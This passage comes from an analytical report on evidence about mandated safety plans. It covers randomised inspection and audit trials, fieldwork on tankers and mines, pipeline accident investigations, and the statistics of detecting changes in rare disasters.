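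The 2022 interpretation seems right. If New Jersey would otherwise have had 15 accidents in a decade and the requirement prevented five, the reduction would be barely larger than the typical chance variation in such a count, which is about four. The data therefore cannot show whether the requirement prevents accidents.

The cost argument is stronger, because it doesn't depend on detecting an effect. The EPA estimates that studying and adopting safer technologies would cost the 662 plants about $209 million a year, while their accidents cost about $278 million a year. To pay for itself, the requirement would have to prevent three-quarters of that damage, far more than any planning law in the record has plausibly achieved. But the damage figure leaves out some harms that are hard to price, and a few accidents account for much of it. Six of the 43 refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly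 toxic gas, accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs.

The agency proposes to keep the analysis for newly designed processes, where changes are cheapest. It would also collect data on which safer designs firms considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the others. Those records could show whether compulsory analysis changes what firms build.

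## Randomised experiments on inspections, audits and safety plans

No government appears to have used a lottery to decide which firms must plan first under a law on safety or pollution plans. A lottery would provide the comparison group that studies of the US meat and chemical rules lacked. New York's randomly timed energy audits are similar to such an experiment, but they cover buildings rather than safety plans.

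Researchers have randomised individual steps by which a law might reduce harm. Workplace inspections reduced injuries by roughly 4% to 10%, and changing how auditors are chosen and paid made them far more honest. In the two trials where workplaces wrote action plans, the benefits were small or hard to distinguish from chance.

Random assignment deals with selection bias and regression to the mean, because careful firms, careless firms and firms that have just had a bad year are about equally likely to end up in either group. When a trial tests several measures together, random assignment doesn't show which of them worked. In most of these trials the control group was also subject to the law, so the results measure the effect of stricter enforcement rather than the effect of the law itself.

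### Enforcing a safety committee law in Bangladesh

The trial most like a planning mandate took place in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees of workers and managers. Each committee must assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter and recommend improvements. The government did little to enforce this requirement, but a group of 29 clothing buyers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, agreed to enforce it on their suppliers. Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, randomly chose which of 84 factories would face this enforcement first.

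In the 41 chosen factories, committee members received two days of training and wrote an action plan with a detailed schedule. The Alliance had to approve each plan and then monitored the factory for six months. A factory that kept failing to carry out its plan risked losing all 29 buyers. The plan followed the Alliance's template and was mainly about meeting the committee law, so factories had less discretion than they do under most planning mandates.

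About five months after the trial began, compliance with the law had risen by 0.20 standard deviations relative to the control group. An index of safety conditions and awareness had risen by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a median factory to about the 56th percentile. At the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15% to 16%.

However, the number of injuries recorded in the factories' official registers rose slightly, mainly because more minor injuries were recorded. Boudreau had expected this, since the committees are meant to encourage workers to report problems. A researcher who relied on the registers alone might have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous.

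By the last visit, nine to ten months after the start, the intensive monitoring had ended. Compliance was still higher in the chosen factories, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant.

The gains were mostly at factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This fits poorly with the idea, suggested by the American and Canadian injury studies, that mandates help most where employers had done least. Perhaps a firm needs both room to improve and managers capable of improving it. The finding needs to be replicated, because splitting 84 factories into groups leaves few in each.

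### Action plans against violence in hospitals

Arnetz, Hamblin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Patient-to-Worker Violence in Hospitals*, tested planning with no inspections or penalties. They identified 42 units with a high risk of violence in a seven-hospital system in the American Midwest and randomly chose half of them to write action plans. One control unit soon dissolved, leaving 41 units with about 2,900 workers.

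The team visited each chosen unit once, for no more than 45 minutes. It showed the supervisor three years of data on violence in the unit and asked for a plan to reduce the violence. Supervisors and their staff chose the measures, which included panic alarms, more frequent security rounds and training in how to calm patients. Seventeen of the 21 units returned a plan.

The table gives the change in the planning units' rates since the three years before the trial, divided by the change in the control units' rates. A ratio below 1 favours planning.

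| Time after the visits | Violent events (95% interval) | Injuries from violence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.48 (0.29–0.80) | 0.70 (0.31–1.58) |
| 12 months | 0.92 (0.52–1.64) | 1.13 (0.43–2.98) |
| 18 months | 1.51 (0.83–2.73) | 1.60 (0.38–6.69) |
| 24 months | 0.92 (0.55–1.55) | 0.37 (0.17–0.83) |

The evidence is weaker than Arnetz and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the intervention worked. Only two of the eight ratios are statistically significant, and they are for different outcomes at different times. Combining the published counts for the full two years gives about 12% fewer events and 32% fewer injuries than expected from the control group's trend. By a rough calculation, neither difference is statistically significant.

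The result at six months came mostly from a jump in the control group's rate, from 8.3 to 14.4 events a year per 100 full-time workers, while the rate in the planning units fell from 8.1 to 6.7. The plans may have held violence down if it was rising throughout the hospitals, but the control group's rate was back to 8.0 by the 18-month follow-up, which makes chance a more likely explanation for the jump.

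Staff also failed to report about 88% of violent incidents, according to a comparison with a questionnaire before the trial. Planning might have led them to report a larger share. If the true number of incidents fell from 100 to 80 while the reported share rose from 12% to 15%, the recorded number would stay at 12.

Even a clear success would have been only partial evidence that a statutory duty to plan works, because the researchers analysed the data for each unit, while firms under a planning mandate must do their own analysis. But nobody penalised a unit that ignored its plan, so a law with enforcement might achieve more.

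### Random safety inspections in the United States

Cal/OSHA inspectors are supposed to check an employer's written injury prevention programme, so the effect of their visits is relevant to whether enforcing a planning mandate works. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not selected. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, and the data cover 1996 to 2006.

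After inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The study found no effect on sales, employment or firms' survival. The US Department of Labor rates the study's evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random selection, and had to choose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The study is therefore not a true randomised trial, though it is reassuring that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

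The study also cannot isolate the effect of checking the written programme, because inspectors enforce prescriptive standards on the same visit and the visit itself may make managers more careful. A rough calculation suggests that the programme rule accounts for a small part of the 9.5% reduction in injuries. If 5% of inspections led to a citation for a specific programme duty, and each such citation cut injuries by 20%, in line with the RAND results, those citations would account for about one percentage point of the reduction. Inspectors' questions may also have prompted improvements without a citation, which this calculation omits.

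The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that federal OSHA used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries causing days off work over four years (p = 0.07). Since OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, an actual inspection reduced these injuries by about 4% (3% ÷ 0.8).

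The 4% estimate is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery passed over. Dividing by the difference in inspection rates instead gives 3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The 4% estimate has the advantage that the team committed to the method in advance.

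Federal OSHA has no general rule requiring written safety programmes. The estimated shares of injuries prevented by California's inspections and by federal ones aren't far enough apart to suggest that checking these programmes makes inspections much more effective, although the studies cover different workplaces and kinds of injury.

Choosing the right workplaces to inspect may matter more. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most.

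### Checking safety management in Norway

A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing inspections of safety management. In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned municipal home-care services to an inspection, a workshop with inspectors, or neither. Ninety-six municipalities took part. The inspectors used a checklist based partly on Norway's internal control rule.

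Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) report in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk factors?* that inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, with an average of seven in each. The researchers also asked managers what they had done or would soon do to improve working conditions. Among managers who reported any measures, 77% in the inspected services mentioned identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 48% in the control group. But only 37% mentioned developing plans for systematic safety management, hardly more than the 33% in the control group. Inspections seem to have prompted services to analyse their hazards but not to plan, although these are self-reports from fewer than 80 managers.

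Neither inspections nor workshops had a statistically significant effect on workers' self-reported health or sick leave over the next 18 months. This is weak evidence that inspections don't work, because only 42% of employees answered the first questionnaire, 65% of those dropped out before the end, and the pandemic began a few months after the inspections.

The groups also differed from the start, despite the lottery. In the year before the trial, workers in the control group averaged 26 days of sick leave for the relevant conditions, while those in the inspected group averaged 12. Afterwards the yearly averages were about 23 and 21, respectively. Simply comparing the changes would make it seem that inspections added nearly 12 days of sick leave per worker each year, but much of the convergence was probably regression to the mean. Garshol and colleagues adjusted for earlier sick leave to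 avoid this mistake.

The researchers had also planned a group that would assess its risks with an online tool, which would produce an action plan naming a person responsible and a deadline for each measure. This group would have been the trial's most direct test of safety plans, but the researchers dropped it when too few municipalities joined.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

In Massachusetts, companies employ or hire the planners who approve their plans. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that a system of this kind can go badly wrong, and that better incentives can help a great deal.

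Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants and randomly put about half under a reformed system for two years. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other plants paid their auditors 24,000 rupees on average. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

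Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but when independent teams repeated the measurements, only 56% were. The reform cut this 29-point gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80% (95% interval roughly 16 to 31 points). Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

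Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the control group, and shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be penalised after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when a plant's pollution was above ten times the limit. Making audits of safety plans more honest may likewise achieve little unless the regulator acts on the findings.

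The trial cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. A government that paid auditors centrally but didn't repeat any of their work might see a much smaller effect.

Plans are also harder to audit than pollution. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but two competent, honest reviewers may disagree about whether a hazard analysis is thorough. Auditors of AI safety plans will face the same difficulty. Repeat visits would work better for checking a plan's factual claims, such as that the firm has installed an alarm or trained its night shift.

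## Inside the plans: fieldwork, surveys and accident investigations

The randomised trials measured the effects of inspections, audits and planning exercises, but they provide little evidence about what firms normally write in their plans or whether anyone uses them. Other researchers have studied this by sailing on ships, visiting mines and reading accident reports. At certified, well-funded companies, they found workers who ignored the official procedures, or who filled in safety forms days before or long after the work. Accident investigators have also found firms that carried out plans based on wrong facts.

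A plan's quality depends on its content, fit and use. The content is good if it identifies the main hazards and sets out measures that would control them. The plan fits if it matches the equipment, people and conditions at the site, and it is in use if people follow it in their daily work. A manual for a standard tanker may have excellent content but fit badly on a ship with unusual pumps, and it achieves nothing if the crew doesn't use it.

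### Four voyages on tankers

*The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya 2012) studied how two tanker companies applied the ship safety code between 2006 and 2009. The fieldwork included interviews with 20 managers at the companies' European offices, 49 days aboard four ships and interviews with 67 seafarers. One would expect the Code to work at these companies if it worked well anywhere, because both held all the required certificates, carried cargoes for major oil companies and had fewer ships detained in port than average.

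Managers thought their safety manuals were sound and blamed accidents on crews who didn't follow them. The seafarers dismissed the manuals and said their own skill and experience kept the ships safe. One chief officer complained that the manual listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone knew, but gave no help when something went wrong. Managers had left out details of individual ships to keep procedures uniform across the fleet. The engineers on one ship relied instead on a manual they updated themselves, which had diagrams of the ship's piping and described hazards that crews had met in earlier jobs. It was a better plan than the official one in that it fit the ship and the engineers used it.

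On all four ships, officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists. They completed some long after the task and falsified others. Bhattacharya saw one officer on watch filling in the planning forms for a passage the ship had already finished. The companies' auditors compared forms with logbooks in great detail, and one auditor said the whole job was checking documents.

Both companies promised not to blame people who reported incidents. But their reporting forms listed lack of ability and failure to follow rules as possible root causes, and one chief officer admitted reporting only injuries and damage. Seafarers on short contracts worried that a bad report would keep them from getting another. Because near misses went unreported, managers lacked information they needed to improve the plans.

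Bhattacharya's conclusion that the Code effectively failed goes further than the evidence, because the ships had good safety records and the study did not compare accidents with and without the Code. Experienced officers may also underrate procedures that have become habits. Still, the falsified forms are clear evidence of paper compliance, which is probably at least as common at companies with worse reputations.

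Surveys have not settled how widespread the problem is. *Managing Safety at Sea* (Anderson, 2013) describes a 2001 survey that sent out more than 70,000 questionnaires and received nearly 3,000 replies, or about 4%. One tanker owner credited the Code with saving $1 million per ship each year, while a ship's second engineer called it a waste of paper and time. In a later IMO survey, at least 96% of 3,109 respondents found the Code useful, but Bhattacharya reports that the experts running the survey rejected this result because they thought the sample was biased towards supporters.

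### Thirteen Australian mines

Distrust between managers and workers also appears in mining. For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) visited 13 mines belonging to two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They interviewed 151 people at the mines, split about evenly between managers and workers, and 12 people in corporate management.

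Minerals Inc had gone beyond what the law required. Its head office set common safety standards, audited every mine and tracked incidents in a database, so it dealt with its mines much as a regulator deals with firms. Recordable incidents fell steadily across the company. But on an index of injuries and audit results over five years, the worst of the five mines in the study scored twice as badly as the best. Coal Company had left safety largely to each mine until recently, and the spread among its eight mines was similar.

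The researchers deliberately chose both leading and lagging mines, so a wide spread was likely at both companies. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that strict central standards do little to improve the worst mines.

At the low-ranked mines, many workers distrusted managers, were less willing to report incidents, and suspected that the procedures existed mainly to protect management. At one mine, workers had to fill in a hazard analysis card at the start of every shift and before each new job. Miners admitted that they often filled in a week's worth of cards at home ahead of time. Workers at a Coal Company mine said that managers gave them no time for such cards and got angry if they stopped work to complete one.

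Underground, the plans depended on deputies, the lowest level of manager. Most had come from the crews they now supervised and spent nearly all day with them, out of sight of senior managers. Several said a supervisor had humiliated them for making a safety decision that slowed production. A deputy who took the safety system seriously risked trouble with both the crew and management, so token compliance was often the least risky choice.

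At Coal Company, mine managers had little faith in head office. One corporate leader admitted quickly losing interest when reading charts of safety systems. A mine manager predicted that the company's planned standards would make no difference at the mine.

Gunningham and Sinclair argue that poor implementation by head office cannot explain the results at Minerals Inc, because a capable corporate team had spent heavily and some mines did well. That seems right, but the link between distrust and poor safety may be weaker than it looks. The index includes audit scores, which presumably fall when people ignore the system, so the link is partly built into the measure. Accidents can also cause distrust. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *The Impact of Safety Culture on Systemic Risk Management*, again found large differences in safety between coal mines in the same company, which at least suggests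 that the first result was not a fluke.

### Ninety-four ships in trouble

Accident reports cover more firms than fieldwork can. In *Maritime safety and the ISM code*, Batalden and Sydnes (2014) identified 478 causal factors in 85 British investigation reports from 2002 to 2010, which covered 94 ships. They matched each factor to a section of the Code.

| Section of the Code | Causal factors | Share | Most common failing |
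|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and personnel | 134 | 28.0% | Crew not properly qualified in practice (59) |
| Company checks and reviews | 81 | 16.9% | Company did not notice departures from procedures or good practice (56) |
| Captain's responsibility | 69 | 14.4% | Poor or missing orders and instructions (44) |
| Plans for shipboard operations | 65 | 13.6% | Missing procedures (31) |
| General duties | 38 | 7.9% | Little or no risk assessment (22) |
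| Maintenance | 36 | 7.5% | Failure to identify critical equipment (about 19) |
| All other sections | 55 | 11.5% | |

All the crews met the formal qualification requirements, but many lacked the skills to operate their ship or its equipment safely. Weak risk assessment accounted for under 5% of the factors. Companies more often failed to prepare their crews or to notice that people had stopped following procedures. In a separate classification by type of human error, 60 factors were routine violations, most often sailing at night without a lookout.

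These counts depend heavily on how failures are classified. If a captain anchors a ship badly, for example, this can be classified as the company's failure to ensure a qualified crew, so almost any mistake at sea can become a failure of safety management. The very serious accidents averaged 6 causal factors and the less serious ones 4.3. More failures may lead to worse accidents, or investigators may look harder when someone has died.

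Ziarati, de Melo Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Project OPTIMISM*, reviewed about 130 accident reports and found, by contrast, that inadequate risk assessments were a common problem. They also found that many reports had poorly supported conclusions or left out basic facts, so a count based on such reports can't be more reliable than the investigations behind them.

### San Bruno

Investigations of single accidents can trace a failure in more detail. In September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traced the rupture to a badly welded seam in pipe that the company had installed in 1956. The flaw was visible when the pipe was installed. It grew over the years until the pipe burst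 during a rise in pressure caused by poorly planned electrical work.

PG&E had an integrity management plan that covered this pipe, but its records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. According to the NTSB's later study, the company's risk assessment also ignored known seam cracks, as well as weaknesses in design and materials. PG&E therefore chose an inspection method that could not detect seam defects. The company's reviews of its own programme were too superficial to reveal the problem, and the state regulator missed it too.

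The prescriptive rules also had a gap, since regulators had exempted existing pipelines from the pressure-testing requirement. The NTSB thought such a test would probably have found the defect, so the rupture was partly a failure of planning and partly a result of the exemption.

Nearly a year later, a large share of the information about the line in PG&E's database was still "assumed, unknown or erroneous", according to NTSB findings quoted in *Feds question transmission safety* (2011), from the local union IBEW 1245. Other operators probably had the same problem. A federal bulletin from January 2011, quoted in Pipeline & Gas Journal (2011), warned that some operators did not know enough about the characteristics of their own pipelines.

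### Palm City

A gas pipeline near Palm City, Florida, ruptured in May 2009 and threw about 106 feet of pipe out of the ground. The gas did not ignite, and only three people were hurt, all with minor injuries. NTSB's *Rupture of Florida Gas Transmission Pipeline and Release of Natural Gas* (2013) reports that the fire chief had to evacuate a high school and a housing estate less than a mile away.

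The operator, Florida Gas Transmission, had left this stretch out of its integrity management programme because it found no site nearby that needed extra protection. PHMSA later decided that the school qualified because some of its structures were within the danger circle. Because of this mistake in the first step of the plan, the operator did not apply the later steps to this stretch of pipe.

Covering the pipe might not have prevented the rupture. The operator had inspected this stretch in 2004, along with covered pipe on the same line, but it used devices that could find dents and metal loss, not the kind of lengthwise cracks that caused the rupture. According to the NTSB's study, the operator chose these devices because its risk analysis gave this type of cracking a very low score, as pipe on the Florida peninsula had no history of it. Yet the operator had reported two such failures,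 in Florida and Alabama in 1984 and 1985, on pipe of about the same age with the same kind of coating. If the operator had covered the pipe but kept the same risk analysis, it would probably have used the same devices and missed the cracks again.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Oil companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had to write spill response plans. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in April 2010, a congressional committee compared the plans of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell. Representative Edward Markey said their content overlapped by 90%. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The presidential commission on the spill found that half of one appendix in BP's plan came from government websites, with no apparent effort to check whether the material applied to the Gulf. The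 federal offshore regulator had approved the plan.

Some overlap between the plans was reasonable because the companies drilled in the same waters, faced the same currents and would have hired many of the same response vessels. But the mention of walruses is strong evidence that neither the companies nor the regulator had checked the text carefully against local conditions. It is less clear that correcting the text would have reduced the damage, since an accurate list of local wildlife does not stop a leaking well.

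### Plans that worked leave no accident report

Accident investigations overstate how often plans fail. Suppose that planning prevents 90 of every 100 accidents. Investigators will study the other ten and find fault with the plan each time, but they will have no reports on the 90 that were prevented. Anderson makes a similar point about the tanker Erika, which broke up off France in 1999 while thousands of other tankers operated without incident.

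Even a fault that appears in most accident reports may not cause accidents. Suppose 60% of ships in accidents lack ship-specific procedures. If 60% of all ships also lack them, there is no sign that the missing procedures matter. If only 30% of all ships lack them, ships without such procedures are about 3.5 times as likely to have an accident ((0.6 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.7)). Neither Batalden and Sydnes nor Ziarati and colleagues give the figure for all ships. Researchers could estimate it by applying the same checklist to similar ships that had no accident.

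Investigators also know which hazard led to the accident, while the people who wrote the plan had to choose among many, so a reasonable choice can look careless in hindsight.

Investigations are much better evidence of how failures happen. The physical evidence from San Bruno establishes that wrong records can lead a firm to choose an unsuitable inspection method and leave a fatal flaw in place. That finding holds even if such cases are rare, and it gives inspectors something specific to check elsewhere.

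### Why firms comply on paper

Cost is the simplest explanation for paper compliance, but it is unlikely to be the whole one. A company saves money by writing one manual for a whole fleet, and a miner who stops to analyse a job isn't producing coal. But Minerals Inc and the two tanker companies spent a lot on their safety systems, and their workers still complied only on paper.

Distrust explains why mines with the same owner and standards had such different results, and why seafarers kept quiet about near misses. However, the evidence comes mostly from interviews, and people at a badly run site may call any grievance a lack of trust.

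Weak inspection gives firms a reason to put effort into documents instead of practice. An auditor who reads only the forms can't tell a falsified form from a record of a real check. But more surveillance can backfire. Some middle managers at Minerals Inc saw the tracking of safety actions as an attempt to control them and refused to report the actions. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, studied mine inspectors in New South Wales who switched from persuasion to a much tougher approach after a disaster. They concluded that persuasion can leave inspectors too close to the industry, but that the tougher approach can be just as counterproductive.

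Firms may also write plans to protect themselves from liability. After an accident, a company can use a detailed procedure to argue that it told the worker what to do. This would explain why manuals contain so many generic instructions, which help a legal defence more than they help a crew. Miners suspected this motive, and one captain complained to Anderson that the paperwork existed to pin the blame on someone. But miners and captains might be blamed themselves, which could bias their views. A better test would compare the plans of similar firms that face different legal risks.

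Distrust and weak inspection are the explanations with the most support in these studies, and they probably reinforce each other. When auditors check only paperwork, a worker who is worried about getting another contract has a strong reason to make the paperwork look perfect.

### Involving workers and checking the site

At the best mines in Gunningham and Sinclair's study, managers consulted workers, answered complaints promptly even when the answer was no, and gave crews more control over safety measures. Workers at one mine embraced a programme of safety observations because managers had involved an influential group of miners from the start. Miners elsewhere usually resisted such programmes. At another of the best mines, the manager had shut down production at great expense to fix a safety problem.

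Managers who do these things probably also run their mines well in other ways, so consultation may be only part of the reason for the better results. The Bangladesh trial assigned factories at random, so it is better evidence that worker-manager committees improve safety, though they did so mostly at well-managed factories.

Consultation is also harder when workers can easily lose their jobs. On the tankers, the most junior seafarers stayed silent in safety meetings because they feared looking disobedient. Bhattacharya therefore recommends more secure employment and welcomes an international labour convention that lets seafarers complain confidentially to inspectors.

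Bhattacharya also wants auditors to ask crews how they do the work, instead of relying on forms. After San Bruno, the NTSB similarly recommended that pipeline auditors verify that each operator has a procedure for keeping its pipe data complete and accurate, and that they compare leaks and failures with the operator's risk model. The comparison seems especially useful because if a supposedly low-risk pipe keeps leaking, an inspector can see that something is wrong without rebuilding the model.

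These recommendations are sensible but largely untested, though the results of California's citations also suggest that inspectors should look beyond the documents.

Outside review has a mixed record. Regulators missed the faults in PG&E's programme and approved a Gulf of Mexico spill plan that listed walruses, which don't live there. Ziarati and colleagues found that ship audits should have caught many of the faults that port inspectors later discovered. A second inspection by a different body therefore seems worthwhile, although some of those faults may have developed after the audit. The Gujarat trial suggests that reviewers need to be financially independent of the firm and know that someone may repeat their work.

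Gunningham, in *Systematic Risk Management*, reports that some Australian mine inspectors, middle managers and union safety leaders prefer prescriptive rules to plans. Gunningham and Sinclair object that mines differ too much for detailed central rules to suit them all. But regulators can combine rules with plans. A compulsory pressure test at San Bruno would probably have revealed the hazard that PG&E's plan missed, and would not have stopped PG&E from planning for others.

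### Can a poor plan still be useful?

A defender of planning mandates could reply that writing even a poor plan makes a firm put someone in charge, gather its records and set up a way to report problems, which may help it do better next time. The plan also gives workers commitments they can hold managers to. One captain told Anderson that the Code, properly used, puts pressure on the office to fix things. Anderson argued that nobody should have expected accidents to fall worldwide as soon as the Code took effect.

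If this is right, plans and practices should improve with experience. The better mines at Minerals Inc are consistent with that, but PG&E's record is discouraging. The gas rule had been in force for more than six years when the San Bruno pipeline ruptured, and the NTSB had already found inaccurate record-keeping at the company after a leak in 1981. On the tankers, officers had got used to the forms but still didn't find them useful.

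A poor plan can also do harm if it takes up time needed for real work or persuades a regulator that a hazard is under control.

The capacity argument is most convincing when a firm starts with little capacity and its own staff write the plan, because writing it makes them learn how the site works. The argument is weaker when a consultant supplies a standard document, as one consultancy did for all five oil companies in the Gulf. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that wrote their first plan themselves with similar firms that bought one, and checking a few years later which group had fixed more of its hazards.

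## Why the effect on rare disasters is hard to measure

Investigators traced the San Bruno rupture to a false record in PG&E's plan, but one investigation can't show whether planning laws make such ruptures rarer. Researchers have to compare the number of ruptures with and without the law, and there are seldom enough ruptures to do this. A study needs about 150 events before a law takes effect to have a good chance of detecting a 30% fall, while accidents on US gas transmission lines kill about two people a year. Researchers can count milder events instead, but these predict disasters only when they come from the same hazards and firms report them consistently. Better study designs help, though some need even more events.

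### How many events a study needs

If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of that distribution equals its mean, so a count typically differs from the mean by about the mean's square root through chance alone.

Suppose we expect λ accidents in a period before the law and rλ in an equally long period after it. For a 30% fall, r is 0.7. The expected difference between the two counts is (1 − r)λ. The variances of independent counts add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √((1 + r)λ).

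A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations further out. The minimum λ therefore satisfies

(1 − r)λ = (1.96 + 0.84)√((1 + r)λ)

Squaring both sides and solving for λ gives

λ = 7.85(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²

Detecting a 30% fall in accidents requires about 148 accidents in the first period (7.85 × 1.7 ÷ 0.09). Detecting a 50% fall requires about 47 (7.85 × 1.5 ÷ 0.25), and detecting a 10% fall requires almost 1,500.

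The formula is an approximation and is less accurate for small counts. The choice of test also matters a little. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) found that the usual test misses some real differences that its alternative detects. For periods of unequal length, researchers can use free software such as statsmodels' *power_poisson_ratio_2indep*. A long record from before the law helps, but even if it gave the exact earlier accident rate, detecting a 30% fall would still require a period after the law in which about 80 accidents would have happened without it.

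### Pipeline incidents and pipeline deaths

The table applies the formula to gas transmission lines to show how many years of data are needed both before and after a new rule. It uses the NTSB counts for covered pipe from 2010 to 2013 and for deaths nationwide from 1994 to 2013.

| True fall | Events needed beforehand | All incidents on covered pipe (10.5 a year) | Corrosion and material failures on covered pipe (1.25 a year) | Deaths nationwide (1.95 a year) |
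|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 4 to 5 years | 38 years | 24 years |
| 30% | 148 | 14 years | 119 years | 76 years |
| 20% | 353 | 34 years | 283 years | 181 years |
| 10% | 1,491 | 142 years | 1,193 years | 765 years |

The rates for covered pipe were measured after the gas rule took effect. If the rule had already halved corrosion and material failures, the earlier rate would have been 2.5 a year, and researchers would need 19 years of data from before the rule and 19 from after it to detect the change. That is still longer than any regulator is likely to wait.

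A study with less data will probably miss a real effect, and will exaggerate any effect it does find. Suppose covered pipe had 42 incidents in the four years before a rule that cuts incidents by 30%. Four years of data after the rule would give a significant result only about a third of the time. To be significant, the count would have to fall to 25 or fewer, an apparent drop of at least 40%, so every significant result would overstate the true effect.

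The national total includes more incidents, but most pipe is outside the rule, so any effect of the rule is a smaller share of that total. Halving the 42 incidents on covered pipe between 2010 and 2013 would have lowered the national total of 375 by less than 6%. At about 94 reported incidents a year, detecting a fall of that size would take about 50 years of data before the rule and 50 years after it, and much else about the industry would change over that time.

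The table understates how much data is needed to detect a fall in deaths. One explosion can kill several people, so deaths are not independent. The variance of the yearly number of deaths was about 14.5, more than seven times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. This multiplies the number of deaths needed by about seven. Detecting a 30% fall would then take over 1,000 deaths before the law, or more than 500 years of data both before and after it.

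### What a clean record can show

Sometimes there are no disasters to count. If each firm has a yearly probability p of a disaster, the chance of none in n firm-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np = −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

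Eight firms that operate for three years without a disaster provide 24 firm-years of data. The rule puts the upper limit on the disaster rate at 3/24, or 12.5% per firm per year. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. With n at 24, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 11.7%. At a rate of 11.7%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the eight firms has a disaster in a given year. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 firm-years without a disaster, or more than 37 years for all eight firms.

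The calculation assumes that the firms' risks are independent and don't change. If all eight firms use the same faulty valve, their three years of operation provide much less information than 24 independent firm-years would. If the firms replace their equipment every year, a clean record with the old equipment is weak evidence about the safety of the new equipment.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule's upper limit as an estimate can also distort comparisons. A firm with no accidents in 50 years would get a rate of 6%, while a firm with one accident in 50 years would get its observed rate of 2%, so the firm with the better record would look three times as dangerous. Multiplying upper limits also makes the result more cautious than it appears. Suppose a disaster requires two independent barriers to fail, and each has passed 300 tests without a failure.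 Multiplying the two limits of 1% gives 1 in 10,000. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the probability that the true figure is below this limit is more than 99%, rather than the apparent 95%.

### When one event decides the average

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few events account for much of the total. About a third of all the property damage from significant gas transmission incidents over 20 years occurred in 2010, the year of the San Bruno pipeline explosion, according to NTSB figures.

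Deaths fell from 24 in the decade before the gas rule to 15 in the decade after, a drop of 38%. But 15 of the 24 earlier deaths happened in 2000. Without that year, the average rises from 1 death a year before the rule to 1.5 after it. If we also leave out 2010, when ten people died, the average falls from 1 to about 0.6. Injuries rose by 24% between the two decades, but fell by 43% if we leave out 2010. Leaving out the worst years doesn't solve the problem, because it excludes the disasters the rule is supposed to prevent.

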